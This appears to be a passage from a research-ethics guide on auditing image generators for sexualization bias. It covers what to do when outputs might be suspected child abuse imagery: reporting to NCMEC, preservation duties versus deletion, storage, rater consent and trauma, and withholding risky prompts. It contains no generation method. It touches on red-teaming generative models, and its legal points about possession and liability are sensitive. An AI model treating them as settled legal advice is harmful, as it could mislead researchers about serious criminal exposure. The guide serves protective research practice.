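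A good report makes clear that the image came from a test. The Tech Coalition's template for companies reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC explains the testing context and the absence of a typical suspect or victim. OpenAI recommends that companies state who was involved, what the content is, whether it appears to be AI-generated, and where and when the events occurred. It also recommends combining related files into one report. A researcher can give the same information without attaching the image and let the police decide how to obtain it.

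### When not to delete automatically

Having a program delete every flagged image keeps anyone from viewing the file and limits how long it exists. This is reasonable for ordinary images that the team no longer needs, but it can cause two problems with suspected illegal images.

If the study takes place at a company with a duty to report, the program may destroy material the company has to preserve. The Tech Coalition states that companies must report illegal content even when it comes from their own red-teaming. It is debatable whether a classifier's flag alone makes a company "aware" of illegal content, so the company's lawyers should settle this before testing.

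Deletion can also look like concealment. Destroying a file to obstruct an investigation is itself a crime, and a researcher who has deleted the image can no longer prove that it was harmless. In the United States, the defence for a small number of images allows prompt destruction, so a university's lawyer might approve automatic deletion in advance. British law has no equivalent rule for images a researcher has generated, so a British team should have the program stop and alert someone instead.

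Holding the flagged files is also a problem because, until someone resolves a false alarm, the team possesses a file it has reason to suspect. If 1% of the 1,200 images trigger a false alarm, the team has 12 files that nobody may safely open. This is another reason to choose ages at which the screening software will rarely flag anyone as young.

### Cloud storage and crowd workers

Uploading the images to a cloud service could make them subject to another country's law, because the service may store copies abroad. The provider may also scan the images and report the account. According to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms don't systematically check whether the CSAM they report is AI-generated, so the police could receive a report that doesn't indicate that the image is synthetic or came from a study.

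Encryption can prevent the company from reading the files, but the researcher still possesses them. The Boston team keeps its images on one encrypted computer, outside the university's automatic backups. It also tells the university's security office about the study, so a technician who finds the folder knows whom to call.

Crowd workers create a similar problem. To show a worker an image, a website sends a copy to the worker's device, which may be in another country. If the image is illegal, the team may have distributed it to someone who never agreed to the risk and has no research defence. The team therefore recruits raters only in the United States and shows them full pictures only after the age check. As a result, it cannot learn whether British raters would judge the images differently.

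Creţu and colleagues paid their outside raters $12 an hour, described the work as a general image annotation study, and told them at the end that some images might have been AI-generated. That was adequate for pictures of children wearing glasses but would not be for suggestive pictures, because raters can't consent to seeing something they don't know about. The Boston team tells raters beforehand that they may see suggestive or nude images of adults, and explains the comparison between women and men only afterwards, so it doesn't influence their scores.

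Real children need stronger protection. Creţu and colleagues used eight public photographs of three child celebrities in an experiment on models adapted to depict particular children. Team members labelled the results because the researchers considered it unethical to give outside workers images of identifiable minors without consent. They promised to delete the adapted models on publication. They later questioned whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, and wrote that ideally they would have sought consent from the children and their parents.

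### Harm to reviewers

Content moderators and police investigators who repeatedly view abuse images can develop symptoms of secondary trauma. They see far more and far worse material than someone rating images of mostly clothed adults, so their experience doesn't show how much harm a study like this would cause. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that reviewing harmful outputs can impose "substantial psychological burdens", but did not measure these burdens. Mai and colleagues list protecting researchers from harmful content among the risks that a legal testing exemption would not fully resolve.

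Avoiding exposure is the most reliable protection. Africa and colleagues did this by examining only the numbers in adaptor files. The Boston team can't, because its study depends on human judgment. Instead, it limits each person to 100 pictures, lets raters skip any picture, and pays them in full if they stop early. Blurring the pictures or showing them in grayscale might also reduce distress, but it could change the ratings, so the team would have to test for that effect first.

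The two researchers with access to the original files may be at greater risk than the raters because they handle the images that others flag. They should be able to leave that role without giving a reason. The team could also ask everyone a few questions about distress before and after rating. Publishing the answers would begin to fill the gap in the evidence.

### What to publish

Suppose raters see a possible minor in six images of women and one image of a man, all of them ordinary pictures. They classify 59 of the remaining 594 images of women and 17 of the remaining 599 images of men as sexualized. The rates are 9.9% and 2.8%, a gap of 7.1 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 9.8.

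The team should also show whether the removals could have changed the result. If all six removed images of women were sexualized and the removed image of a man was not, the gap among all 1,200 images would be 8.0 points. If none of the six were sexualized and the image of the man was, the gap would be 6.8 points.

Along with these figures, the team publishes the exact model version and settings, the results for each wording, the agreement among raters, and the software's error rates for women and men. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* advises AI companies to separate content found in red-teaming from content made by users, and to explain how they compiled their figures. A company running this study should follow this advice so that readers don't mistake its test results for reports of abuse by customers.

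The team can publish its three prompts because they ask for ordinary pictures of adults. If one had produced a suspected illegal image, the team would withhold that prompt's wording and inform the developer. Africa and colleagues likewise limited their most actionable findings. Creţu and colleagues withheld a set of images they had labeled by whether a child was present, because offenders could have used the labels to test their own software.

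Computer security researchers often tell a developer about a flaw and wait for a fix before publishing. Mai and colleagues argue that this works poorly for abuse imagery, because no central body coordinates such reports and many of the services involved profit from the flaw. Their objection is weaker for a bias study of a mainstream model, whose developer has a reputation to protect. But if the model is open, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

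Releasing a model carries more legal risk than releasing counts. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that researchers who provide a generative model may face legal risk over what users make with it. The type of image, the moderation policies and the model's intended purpose can affect liability. If the team retrains the generator to reduce the gap, it should get separate legal advice before sharing the retrained model.

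Mai and colleagues also asked specialists in policy and law enforcement to read their draft for sensitive details. The Boston team could do the same, but it should keep the final decision about its findings, because a reviewer who is right that a prompt is dangerous may also object, without good reason, to an embarrassing statistic.

### What withholding costs other researchers

The team can publish a table with one row per image, giving the stated age, wording, scores and labels but no pictures. Other researchers can then recalculate every result and try different cutoffs, but they can't check whether the raters judged the images well.

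In an adult-only study, the team can keep the 1,193 images in which no rater saw a minor and let other researchers rescore them on its computer under a written agreement. It can't do this for the seven images it removed, and a team studying images of girls might not be able to do it at all.

Another team can also repeat the experiment with the same model and fresh noise. With samples of this size, chance could make the two gaps differ by almost 4 points, so a second gap of 3.5 points wouldn't contradict the first. For a commercial generator, even this kind of repeat may become impossible once the company withdraws the version tested.

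Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations could eventually repeat stand-in tests on real abuse material under the UK testing scheme. To prepare, a university team could give an authorised tester its full protocol and code, including the parts it withheld from publication. The tester could then publish only how closely the stand-in results matched those from the real material.
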